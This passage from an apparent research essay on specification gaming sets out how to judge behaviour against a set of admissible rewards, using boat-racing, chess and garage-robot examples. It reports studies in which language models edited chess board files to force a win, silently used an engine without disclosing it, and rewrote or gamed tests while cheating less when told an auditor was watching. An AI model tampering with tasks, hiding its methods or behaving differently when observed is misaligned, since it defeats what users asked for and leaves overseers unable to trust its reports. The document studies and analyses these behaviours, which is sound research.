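Now suppose someone admits a fourth reward, D = points. This is the reward the agent received, and a person could play CoastRunners just for the score. Under D, looping earns 1.2 and ordinary racing earns 1.0, so looping is no longer poor under every admissible reward.

The same thing happens with any proxy, because a system that games a proxy will normally score higher on it than the reference policy does. If the proxy is itself admissible, the behaviour is fine under at least one admissible reward, so "poor under all" can never apply. We could exclude D, but we would need a better reason than that including it gives the wrong answer.

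Requiring only most of the rewards to agree seems to solve the problem. Looping is poor under three of the four, because it does worse than ordinary racing under A, B and C and better only under D.

But the count depends on how we list the rewards. Someone who thinks points are what matters could reasonably list several versions of that view: points; points − 0.1 × damage; points − 0.05 × damage; and points + 0.1 × speed. Looping beats ordinary racing under these by 0.20, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.15 respectively. If these four versions replace D, looping is poor under only three of the seven rewards, so it is no longer poor under most of them.

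| Admissible rewards | Looping is poor under | Average gain from looping | Shortcut is poor under | Average gain from shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 of 3 | −1.45 | 1 of 3 | 0.00 |
| A, B, C, D | 3 of 4 | −1.04 | 2 of 4 | −0.15 |
| A, B, C and four versions of D | 3 of 7 | −0.53 | 5 of 7 | −0.34 |

The gains are relative to ordinary racing, with equal weight on every reward listed. In the last row, the majority rule accepts looping and rejects the shortcut, which is close to the opposite of what most people would say. This result comes from listing one opinion four times, not from any change in what people think about the race.

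### Sharing weight between near-copies

The obvious fix is to make similar rewards share their weight. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud (2025) studies the general problem, which also arises when benchmarks contain several nearly identical tasks or voting advice websites contain nearly identical political questions. Berriaud looks for weightings that treat all elements symmetrically, change continuously as elements move, and make near-copies share weight so that their number does not bias the result.

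We can count exact copies once, but near-copies are harder because similarity is a matter of degree. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) handles near-copies by choosing a distance and treating any two elements closer than that as neighbours. Its general construction uses a range of distances, up to a maximum that the user sets.

A simplified version works well enough for the boat race. It treats each reward as a list of four feature weights, measures the straight-line distance between lists, joins rewards closer than some threshold, and gives every resulting group an equal share.

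| Threshold | Groups | Weight on rewards under which looping is poor | Weight on rewards under which the shortcut is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Seven separate rewards | 43% | 71% |
| 0.5 | A; B; C; the four versions of D | 75% | 50% |
| 1.05 | A; C; B with the four versions of D | 73% | 33% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the four versions of D share the weight that D had alone, and looping is poor under most of the weight again. It stays that way at 1.05, where B joins the group because B and D both reward points. But the verdict on the shortcut changes from poor under most of the weight to an exact tie, and then to acceptable under most of it.

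Sharing weight turns the judgement about what to count into judgements about how to measure distance and how close is close enough. These are easier to state openly and to check. A verdict that holds across a wide range of thresholds, like the one on looping, deserves more trust than one that holds only for a narrow range.

Handling copies well doesn't show that four distinct views should have equal weight. Somebody has to defend the weights before a majority means much, whether they are probabilities or counts of how many people would accept each view.

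### Averages

Counting rewards also ignores how much is at stake. Looping loses 2.05 under C and gains 0.20 under D, but a majority rule treats these as one vote each. An average takes the sizes into account. If reward Rᵢ has weight wᵢ, the average gain of policy π over the reference policy π₀ is

Σ wᵢ [ J(π, Rᵢ) − J(π₀, Rᵢ) ]

and the rule calls π poor if this is negative. By this rule looping is poor in all three rows of the earlier table. With A, B and C equally weighted among themselves, D would need about 88% of the total weight to reverse the result.

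The average is therefore much harder, but not impossible, to manipulate by adding copies. Adding 22 exact copies of D to A, B and C would be enough, as would multiplying a single D by 22. This is why an average needs a common scale as well as defensible weights.

A more basic objection is that averaging brings back the single reward function. Because the return is linear in the reward, averaging a policy's returns under several rewards gives the same number as its return under the average reward. For A, B and C with equal weights, the average reward is

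finish + ½ speed + ⅓ points − ⅓ damage

The shortcut and ordinary racing both have a return of 1.55 under this reward. The average rule therefore rates them equally good, although none of the three rewards does. Shifting a little weight from B to A makes the shortcut better than racing, and shifting it from A to B makes the shortcut count as gaming.

If the set represents ignorance about which reward is true, averaging the rewards is a reasonable way to make a decision, since someone who doesn't know the true reward may still have to act. But it is a strange way to judge whether behaviour went against the designer's intent, because it relies on a trade-off she never chose, such as a unit of speed being worth one and a half units of points.

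### Percentiles

Between a simple average and a rule that considers only the worst reward, there is a family of rules that look at a chosen part of the distribution. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, take two of them from finance. Let X be the gain over the reference policy, which varies with the reward. The value at risk at level α is the largest number x for which

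Pr(X ≥ x) ≥ α

If α is 0.95, the gain is at least as large as the value at risk under reward functions that hold 95% of the weight. The conditional value at risk is roughly the average gain over the worst 5%. Brown and colleagues prefer the conditional version, partly because value at risk doesn't measure how bad the worst cases are. They then balance the conditional value at risk against the ordinary average.

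An experiment by Brown and colleagues shows that the policy with the best average return can do badly in the worst cases. A factory has to decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving the parts alone is cheap on average but might be very expensive, especially in old machines. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions from a distribution over these costs. The policy with the best average return never replaced anything, while the one with the best conditional value at risk, at α = 0.99, always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in machines midway through their lives. Intermediate policies gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the worst cases.

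In a second experiment, the policy's route depended on whether the percentile applied to the return or to the gain over a demonstrator. The demonstrator had walked only on white cells, which left the penalty for red cells uncertain. A cautious policy based on returns took a shortcut across a red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too. A cautious policy based on gains avoided red entirely. Reward functions that penalize every cell also lower the demonstrator's return, so they matter less when the policy is compared with her.

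Value at risk puts "all" and "most" on one scale for judging gaming. It is negative exactly when the policy is worse than the reference under reward functions holding more than 1 − α of the weight. At α = 0.5 this means a simple majority, and at α = 0.05 it means more than 95%, which is close to "all". At α = 0.95, more than 5% is enough. That level is sensible for a robot choosing a safe plan, but a test for gaming at this level would flag the shortcut and almost anything else controversial.

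We can also reverse the conditional version for this purpose by averaging the gain over the rewards most favourable to the behaviour, instead of the worst cases, and calling the behaviour poor only if that average is negative. With equal weights on A, B, C and D, the most favourable half for looping is D and B, and the average gain is (0.2 − 0.8)/2 = −0.3. For the shortcut it is A and C, and the average is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = +0.3. Even with D in the set, this rule classes looping as poor but not the shortcut.

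This rule is attractive because it gives the behaviour the benefit of the doubt without letting one unusual reward excuse everything. But it still needs the rewards to be on a common scale, and someone has to choose the fraction. If it uses the most favourable quarter instead of half, only D counts and looping passes. If the set contains four versions of D, looping passes even with half.

### Three meanings of "poor under all"

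"Poor under all admissible rewards" can itself mean several things. So far it has meant that a policy is below the reference, but we could also compare the policy with other things the system might have done:

- **Below the reference:** the reference policy does better under every reward.
- **Beaten by one alternative:** some single policy does better under every reward.
- **Best under none:** under every reward some policy does better, but it may be a different policy each time.

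If a policy does worse than the reference policy under every reward function in the set, and the system could have followed the reference policy, then a single alternative beats that policy under every reward function. If a single alternative beats a policy under every reward function, then that policy is not the best under any of them. Neither implication holds in reverse.

Suppose that there are two admissible rewards and three policies, with these returns:

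| Policy | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the first | 1 | 0 |
| Specialist in the second | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The compromise, like the robot's quick round of polishing and dusting, isn't the best option under either reward, but no alternative beats it under both. If we defined "poor under all" as "best under none", we would have to call the compromise poor and approve of both specialists.

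Being beaten by one alternative is a better test of whether a policy is wasteful, but it is too strict a test for gaming. A boat might improve on ordinary racing under A, B and C and still miss a slightly better route, which would not mean it had exploited a proxy. The natural meaning of a gaming verdict is therefore still that the policy falls below the reference.

Calling a policy poor whenever some alternative beats it under most rewards would be worse still. Suppose three rewards rank policies X, Y and Z, from best to worst, as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Then X beats Y under two of the three rewards, Y beats Z under two, and Z beats X under two, so every available policy would count as poor. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. Comparing every policy with the same reference policy prevents this.

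### Domination and mixtures of rewards

The compromise looks better under mixtures of the two rewards. If the first reward has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the specialists earn w and 1 − w, while the compromise earns 0.6 whatever w is. The compromise is therefore best when w is between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the compromise is slightly worse, no weight w makes it the best policy. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with the payoffs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Each pair represents one person's payoffs in two possible states of the world, but the arithmetic is the same for one policy's returns under two rewards. For every w, at least one specialist has a weighted average of 0.5 or more, while the compromise has 0.4. Neither specialist beats the compromise under both rewards,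 but a policy that tosses a coin to choose which specialist to follow does, because it earns 0.5 on average under each.

These two examples illustrate a general lemma. Suppose there are finitely many rewards R₁, …, Rₖ and the system may use any random policy. Then exactly one of the following is true of a policy π:

- some policy, possibly a random mixture of others, does better than π under every one of the rewards;
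- π is optimal under some mixture w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ, where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1.

Either some policy does better than π under every reward, or π is optimal under some mixture of the rewards. Both cannot be true, because a policy that does better under every reward also does better under every mixture. To see why one must be true, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its returns under the k rewards. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the points for all stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and no dents. If no point in this shape is better than π in every coordinate, then π lies on the part of the surface that faces towards higher returns. We can rest a flat sheet against the surface there, and the direction it faces gives the weights under which π is optimal.

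The lemma came to machine learning from statistics and game theory. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025) call it the Wald–Pearce lemma in *Rationalizing dynamic choices* and extend it to sequences of choices. In one of their examples, a firm can bet now on one of two technologies, which pays 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if not. It can also wait to find out which is right, but waiting multiplies every payoff by a factor δ, which is less than 1. Waiting therefore earns at most 5δ. Either bet guarantees 3, so comparing waiting with a single bet rules it out only if δ is below 3/5. Choosing the bet by a coin toss gives an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right, which rules out waiting whenever δ is below 4/5.

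For the same reason, the lemma fails if the system may use only deterministic policies. No single alternative then beats the compromise at (0.4, 0.4), but the compromise is not best under any mixture. The lemma can also fail for an infinite set of rewards that leaves out part of its boundary, as Schervish and colleagues show with a set of probabilities.

If some weights can be 0, an action can be optimal even when it only ties with another action that is better under one of the rewards. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which one action earns 0.8 and 0.2 under two rewards, and another earns 0.8 and 0.7. If all the weight is on the first reward, the two actions tie, so the first action is optimal even though the other earns more under the second reward. Requiring every weight to be positive rules out such cases.

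To show that no mixture of the admissible rewards makes a policy optimal, the lemma lets us find one policy that beats it under every reward instead of checking infinitely many mixtures. To show that some mixture does, we only need to find one set of weights under which the policy is optimal.

Such an alternative need not be complicated. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, in systems judged by long-run average costs, a user who always welcomes a reduction in any cost needs to mix no more deterministic policies than there are objectives.

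In the boat race, ordinary racing scores higher than looping under A, B and C, so looping is not optimal under any mixture of the three, whatever compromise that mixture makes between finishing, speed, points and an undamaged boat. Justifying looping requires a reward outside this set, such as D.

### Why some cases stay undecided

The shortcut is an example of a general problem. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. They proved that, if we consider all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, or at least one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy has the same return under it.

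At first A and C seem to be a counterexample. Both put the shortcut first, ordinary racing second and looping last. But consider a boat that picks a plan at random before each race, taking the shortcut with probability 0.85 and looping with probability 0.15. Its returns are

Under A: 0.85 × 1.90 + 0.15 × 0 ≈ 1.62, compared with 1.50 for ordinary racing

Under C: 0.85 × 1.35 + 0.15 × (−0.90) ≈ 1.01, compared with 1.15 for ordinary racing

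The random boat is better than ordinary racing under A and worse under C. Both rewards rank the three behaviours in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. Ordinary racing is 79% of the way up from looping to the shortcut under A, and 91% under C. Any mixture of looping and the shortcut that takes the shortcut between 79% and 91% of the time is therefore better than ordinary racing under A and worse under C.

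Skalse and colleagues' proof generalizes this. It considers two non-trivial rewards that never conflict, a policy that is best under both and a policy that is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives every level of return from worst to best under each reward. Any third policy therefore matches some mixture under the first reward and some mixture under the second. If these were different mixtures, one halfway between them would be better than the third policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the rewards would conflict. Each policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, which means the rewards rank all policies identically.

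This proof lets a policy toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Skalse and colleagues give another proof for policies that look only at the current state, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general one with a simple geometric picture. At any policy, each reward has a direction of change that raises its return fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. If they coincide at every policy, the rewards are equivalent.

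Ignoring unlikely policies does not help much. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are close to optimal under some reward, or only nearly deterministic policies. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, which is why A and C can agree about three boats. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward and any finite list of policies, there is a non-trivial, non-equivalent reward that never conflicts with it on that list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails if the policies' occupancy measures all lie on one straight line.

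The theorem concerns conflicts between some pair of policies, but judging whether a policy is gaming means comparing it with a fixed reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this by applying the definition of hackability to only two policies, a trained one and a reference. Using the theorem to show that some cases are undecided therefore takes one more step.

Suppose the admissible set contains two rewards R₁ and R₂ that are neither trivial nor equivalent. By the theorem, there are policies π and π′ such that π is better under R₁ and π′ is better under R₂. Suppose also that the reference policy takes every action in every state at least occasionally. Write μ for an occupancy measure, with μ₀ for the reference policy's, and consider

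μ₀ + ε (μ_π − μ_π′)

If ε is small enough, all these frequencies stay positive, and some policy has exactly this occupancy measure. Since returns are linear in the occupancy measure, this policy's return differs from that of the reference by

ε [ J(π, R₁) − J(π′, R₁) ] > 0 under R₁

ε [ J(π, R₂) − J(π′, R₂) ] < 0 under R₂

A policy that is better than the reference policy under one admissible reward and worse under another is an undecided case, and adding more rewards to the set cannot change this. A set with genuinely different members therefore always leaves some cases undecided, at least when the reference policy is as varied as the argument assumes.

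Human play is probably varied enough, since people occasionally do almost anything, but a rigid reference policy may not be. Suppose only A and C are admissible and the reference policy is the shortcut. The shortcut is the best of the three behaviours under both rewards, so ordinary racing, looping and every mixture that includes them are worse than the reference under both, and none of these cases is undecided. A reference policy that good would make most of the discussion unnecessary.

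The angle between two rewards, treated again as lists of feature weights, gives a rough idea of how often they disagree. A and C are 45 degrees apart. If the differences between policies were equally likely to point in any direction, the two rewards would disagree on 45/180, or a quarter, of all comparisons. A and B are 60 degrees apart and would disagree on a third. Real differences are not spread so evenly, because a boat that finishes sooner usually has less time to collect points.

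Many of these disagreements are too small to matter. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and suggest counting a conflict only if the difference in true reward exceeds some tolerance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a similar idea for errors in a model of the environment, requiring both differences to exceed the tolerance. We can do the same for undecided cases if the rewards share a common scale. When we compare mixtures of the three boat behaviours with ordinary racing, A and C conflict most over a mixture that gains about 0.13 under one and loses about 0.13 under the other. A tolerance slightly above that leaves nothing undecided between them. If B is also admissible, the tolerance must rise to 0.4, because the shortcut gains 0.4 under A and loses 0.6 under B.

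The theorem also does not affect the clear cases. Looping scores at least 0.8 below ordinary racing under each of A, B and C, so small changes to the boat's behaviour cannot make it acceptable. Even a boat that takes the shortcut in most races is worse than ordinary racing under all three rewards if it loops in more than about 21% of races.

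## Judging a disputed case: language models told to beat a chess engine

Hardly anyone thinks the looping boat did what its designers wanted. People disagree much more about language models that, when told to beat a strong chess engine, altered the game instead of playing it. Some call this cheating, and others think the models followed their instructions. Judging the case against a set of admissible rewards shows where the two sides disagree. It also shows that part of the dispute is about a separate question, what the models understood.

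### The experiment

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, suspected that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason would pursue goals relentlessly, even by means that people would not want. Its researchers gave several models access to a computer's command line and told them to win against Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. They explained how to submit moves by running a script, and invited each model to look around before starting a game as Black. The models could access the files that stored the game.

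In one run that TIME described, OpenAI's o1-preview was losing and wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded where the pieces stood, giving itself a dominant position, and the engine resigned. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that in other attempts, some models left the board alone and used Stockfish to choose their own moves.

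In the first version of the experiment, in early 2025, o1-preview tried to hack the game in 37% of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. None of the other five models tried without hints from the researchers. Palisade later repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports hacking in 88% of o3's runs, and says GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still hacked only when nudged. o3 also hacked when the prompt left out the invitation to look around.

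### The argument over the prompt

Critics of the experiment argue that editing a game file is not cheating in itself. A programmer might edit one to check that Stockfish resigns in hopeless positions, and a player might do so to practise finishing off a won game. In a tournament it would be cheating, because the result is supposed to reflect skill, but the experimenters didn't mention a tournament or a test of skill. They asked the model to win a game it had almost no chance of winning by ordinary play, and told it to look around. A reasonable reader might take this for a puzzle with a trick solution. If you were locked in a room that opened only when you beat a chess engine, nobody would call you a cheat for editing the file.

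Defenders accept that the prompt is somewhat ambiguous but think the behaviour is still much closer to cheating than to fair play. They argue that chess has well-defined rules, that the models know them, and that people who ask for a win at chess usually want one within the rules. They add that most of the models tested did not tamper with the game. The critics reply that the rules of chess are the same everywhere, so nobody can tell from them whether a particular task is a game of chess or a puzzle that happens to involve a chess program.

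The comparison between models is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the ordinary interpretation was available, but readers often interpret an ambiguous request differently. The models may also differ for other reasons. o1-preview hacked more often in preliminary tests, and Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, suggested to TIME that OpenAI might since have tightened its guardrails. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues make a similar argument about their own tests, admitting that the tasks may contain ambiguities they missed but pointing out that for most tasks, at least one model rarely games the task. This is a good reason to think the tasks are not hopelessly confusing, but it does not show that only one interpretation is acceptable.

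One critic compares the models to landscapers who are asked to clear up a mess by someone waving at some scattered branches. If they also demolish a white gazebo, that reveals something worrying about them, but if they clear away an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, it shows only that the instructions were bad. Those who defend calling the chess case specification gaming answer that all specification gaming starts with imperfect instructions, and that the boat-racing agent still counts as an example even though its score was an ambiguous guide to racing.

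Both points are compatible with using a set of rewards. Demolishing the gazebo is poor under every acceptable interpretation of the request, while clearing away the sculpture is acceptable under at least one. We have to list the rewards for the chess case to see which example it resembles.

### Three things a user might want

The researchers wanted to find out whether models would tamper with the game, so their own aims are no guide to what counts as good behaviour. The relevant designer is an imaginary user who gives the same instructions in earnest. She could plausibly want any of these:

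- **To win by any available means.** The reward is 1 for a recorded win and 0 otherwise.
- **To win by legal moves.** The reward is 1 for a win in a game that nobody has altered, 0 for a loss, and −1 for altering the game. Help from other software is allowed.
- **To see unaided skill.** The reward measures the quality of the moves that the model works out for itself, and is 0 if there are none.

The natural reference policy is for the model to choose its own moves, which means losing to Stockfish. Suppose this policy scores 0.3 for unaided skill.

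| Behaviour | Any means | Legal moves | Unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose its own moves and lose (reference policy) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Copy an engine's moves and win | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alter the board and win | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The −1 matters because an altered game that earned 0 under the second reward would tie with an honest loss, so it would not count as poor. A user who wants a proper game presumably prefers an honest loss to a fake win, but that preference does not follow from the words "win by legal moves".

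Altering the board is worse than ordinary play under two of the three rewards, so it is undecided if we require all the rewards to agree and poor if we require only most of them to agree. Copying an engine's moves is worse only under the third reward, so it is undecided if we require all the rewards to agree and acceptable if we require only most.

Altering the board is poor under every other admissible reward, so the argument about it depends on whether a reward for winning by any means is also admissible. If it is, "poor under all" cannot apply, just as it could not apply to the boat once somebody admitted a reward for points alone.

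The critics have a better case for their reward, winning by any means, than there is for points, because they can describe people who would be happy with an edited file. But in most of their examples, the person has a purpose that she would mention if she asked someone else to do the job. A programmer who wanted to see Stockfish resign would ask for a position in which Stockfish is losing, not for a win. The puzzle is an exception, because people who set puzzles don't reveal the trick. It therefore seems fair to give winning by any means a small weight rather than exclude it. Altering the board then scores poorly under the rewards that hold most of the weight, but not under all of them.

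One defender offered to bet that more than half of ordinary people, given a neutral description of the experiment, would say the model cheated. Such a survey could help set the weights on the admissible rewards, but it could not establish that the behaviour is poor under every one of them, because an interpretation that only a minority favours may still be acceptable.

### Measuring "your ability"

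In a later experiment, the disputed behaviour was using an engine rather than altering the board. Dean Valentine had given a chess task to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a Claude model. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated the Astra test with the same prompt and closely matched settings. The prompt stated that Astra was being evaluated on its "ability to play chess" and that the aim was to measure its ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Astra played one game as White and scored only if it won.

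As Hoang expected from Valentine's experiment, Astra used the Stockfish engine in its environment. It did so in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output. To test whether "your ability" has to exclude tools, especially for a model whose developer trained it to use them, Hoang then linked the phrase to a file that defined "your own ability" as the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Hoang also looked for shorter wordings that would work without forbidding the engine.

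| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| Linked file with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" instead of "your ability", with no file | 1 of 10 |
| Three short linked files that mention only reasoning | 0 of 10 each |
| Short linked file: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Astra lost all five games with the full definition. With "your own reasoning" in the prompt, it won one game and lost nine.

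Under the original wording, a reward for winning by any means is hard to defend, because a win on an altered board isn't evidence of anyone's ability to play chess. Two admissible rewards remain: winning by legal moves, which the engine would help Astra do, and showing unaided skill, which the user couldn't see if Astra used the engine. The user wants the first if Astra's ability includes its tools, and the second if it doesn't. The new wordings exclude the first, since moves copied from an engine are not the product of Astra's own reasoning.

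| Prompt | Behaviour | Poor under | Verdict under "all" | Verdict under "most" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Win against a powerful chess engine" | Altering the board | 2 of 3 | Undecided | Poor |
| "Win against a powerful chess engine" | Copying an engine's moves | 1 of 3 | Undecided | Not poor |
| "Your ability to play chess" | Copying an engine's moves | 1 of 2 | Undecided | Tie |
| "Your own reasoning" | Copying an engine's moves | 1 of 1 | Poor | Poor |

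It is better to break the tie by arguing about the weights than by listing unaided skill twice, once for winning unaided and once for finding good moves unaided, which would repeat the copying problem. Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves, and a win with Stockfish's moves mostly measures Stockfish. These seem good reasons to give unaided skill more than half the weight. Using the engine is then poor under the reward function with most of the weight, even with the original wording.

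If we require all the rewards to agree, all 20 games with the original wording are undecided, and one of the ten games with "your own reasoning" is a clear case of gaming. It would be misleading to compare 20 of 20 with 1 of 10 as if both were rates of gaming, because the new wording changed the standard as well as the behaviour.

### What so small a test can show

Chance does not plausibly explain the effect of the full definition. If the wording had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 53,130 chance that the five games in which the model didn't use the engine were exactly the five with the definition. But five games are too few to establish that engine use became rare. A model that used the engine in 45% of games would avoid it in all five about 5% of the time. Likewise, one game in ten is just about compatible with a true rate of 40%.

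Hoang tried 41 configurations three times each and then ran the five most promising another ten times. The extra runs help rule out wordings that did well at first only by luck, but the five were still chosen as the best of 41, so a user's first attempt might work less well. The test also covers only one model and one task. Hoang had no credits to run the Claude half.

Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, compares such a system to a genie that grants the intended wish only if the wording is very precise. An experimenter can try different phrasings and see which work, but someone using the system in practice has to know in advance that it will do what they meant. This objection holds even if using the engine was a reasonable interpretation, because a reasonable misunderstanding can still do damage.

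How worrying this is depends on how precise the wording has to be. "Your own reasoning" is ordinary English and only one word longer than the original. But "your own knowledge" sounds like much the same request, and Astra still used the engine in three of ten games. With so few games, that difference from the other short files could easily be chance.

### What the model knew

Whether behaviour is poor under the admissible rewards depends on what it achieves and what the designer could have meant, not on whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. The boat-racing agent had no concept of a race, but its looping was still gaming. A model could also use an engine believing this was forbidden, when it was exactly what its user wanted.

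The dispute over the chess experiment confuses whether the model meant to do wrong with whether it behaved poorly. Critics object to words like "cheating" and "hacking" largely because these words suggest that the model knew better. Defenders correctly answer that specification gaming has never required malice, but this does not show that the behaviour was poor under every acceptable interpretation.

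Hoang argues that the effect of the new wording weakens the case that Astra knowingly broke a rule it understood. An experiment by Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, is a reason to be cautious about this inference. They gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one program had to ignore case and punctuation when it checked for palindromes, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

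Five of the seven models cheated, in a total of 467 episodes, either by editing the tests or by making the program pass the wrong one. Two AI judges agreed that in 97% of these episodes, the model's reasoning showed it had recognized the conflict. Ozer and Nti then ran 280 more episodes, adding an instruction that the specification takes priority and that the model should leave the wrong test failing and explain why. No model cheated in any of these episodes. A clarification can therefore stop cheating even in models that had already noticed the conflict.

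However, a model can notice a conflict without knowing how to resolve it. The original instructions gave the models two standards, and passing every test is arguably an acceptable interpretation of them. It is more telling that in 34% of the cheating episodes, the model's reasoning described its approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. o1-preview's remark about winning fairly similarly shows that the model could tell a fair win from an unfair one, but in the same sentence it argued that the task did not require fairness.

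Astra may have misunderstood what the tester wanted, or it may have guessed that she wanted unaided play but treated anything the prompt did not exclude as allowed. Either way, we would expect it to stop using the engine once the prompt was clearer, so Hoang's results cannot distinguish between these explanations. They are mainly evidence against the possibility that Astra would use the engine however clearly the prompt excluded it. A linked definition might also have suggested to Astra that somebody was watching for engine use. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the model Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 episodes, but in 26 of 60 when it was warned that a human auditor would review its changes.

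Astra's silence about the engine is also hard to interpret, because a model with something to hide would keep quiet, but so might one that regarded the engine as an ordinary tool. In the programming tasks, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash recognized the conflict every time they cheated. Kimi K3 clearly explained it to the user in 70 of its 83 such episodes, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its 120.

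Estimates of awareness depend on what counts as awareness. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined what models wrote in 681 runs where they had exploited shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. In 404 of the runs (59%), the model identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In 291 of those 404, it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. In the other 113 (17% of all runs), it expressed doubt about the method's validity.

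Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid solutions and exploitable bugs in text-based games. They deliberately left it unclear whether the model was allowed to read other files. They argue that the hacks were intentional, partly because a model that hacked once almost always did so again. Repetition suggests that the model acted on purpose, but a model that thought it was allowed to read the file would also read it repeatedly. Roth and colleagues accept that one cannot always tell whether a hack was intentional, since a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

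An explicit ban gives clearer evidence on both questions. When Roth and colleagues forbade hacking and unintended behaviour, hack rates fell for every model they tested with the ban, but not to zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that telling models not to use a specific exploit reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. A ban means the admissible set no longer includes rewards that would make the behaviour acceptable, and the model has been told the rule. If the model still exploits the task deliberately, its behaviour is gaming, and it is hard to argue that it misread the request.

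## Training a system against the whole set

A designer can use the set of admissible rewards to choose how a system should behave, as well as to judge behaviour it has already produced. To make that choice, she needs a rule that turns many reward functions into one policy.

### Minimax regret

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) starts from the observation that people find it very hard to put exact numbers on what they want. In its method, the user gives only an upper and a lower bound for each reward, and the admissible set contains every reward function within those bounds.

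An obvious rule is maximin: choose the policy whose worst return across the set is highest. Regan and Boutilier prefer to look at regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward. With J*(R) again for the highest return that any policy can reach under R,

Regret(π, R) = J*(R) − J(π, R)

A policy's maximum regret is its largest regret under any reward in the set. The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose maximum regret is smallest.

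Suppose a robot can clear out a garage or dust some shelves. Clearing the garage is worth 10 if the owner wants the space and 0 if she wants to keep everything in it. Dusting is worth 1 either way.

| | Return if she wants the space | Return if she wants to keep everything | Worst return | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the garage | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dust the shelves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

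Under maximin, the robot dusts, because clearing the garage could return 0. Under minimax regret, it clears the garage, because it would give up at most 1 by doing so, while dusting could give up 9. If the robot may choose at random, it can lower its maximum regret from 1 to 0.9 by clearing the garage with probability 0.9.

Regret is less cautious than maximin because it ignores losses that no policy could have avoided. If every policy does badly under one particular reward, that reward dominates a maximin choice but has little effect on regret. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change regret, but changing the rewards' relative scale does.

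If a policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy beats it by more than δ under any reward in the set. When δ = 0, the policy is optimal under every reward in the set, so the designer has no reason to make her wishes more precise.

### Asking only what matters

Regan and Boutilier use this to decide what to ask the user. Their program asks "is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. To pick a question, the program multiplies each interval's width by how often one of two policies visits that state-action pair, which is better than asking about the widest interval. The two policies are the one with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that beats it by the most under some admissible reward. If neither policy ever visits a pair, an answer about its reward is unlikely to change anything.

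In tests on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, using simulated answers, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. When it finished, the reward intervals still had 68% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest interval cut the total width to 16% of the original but reduced regret more slowly.

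In a second test, a program had to divide computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, and the program asked about only 12% of the pairs. When maximin guided the questions instead, they covered 68%. Because it asked more useful questions, the regret method even produced better worst-case returns than maximin, except very early on.

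These results are good evidence that a designer can leave much of her intent imprecise and still get definite behaviour. However, the simulated user had an exact reward function and could answer every question. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the reward lies very close to b. That is reasonable for someone who thinks b is about right, but it attributes a precise value to someone who has no view at all. On the ambiguity reading, it would be better to leave the interval unchanged and ask about something else.

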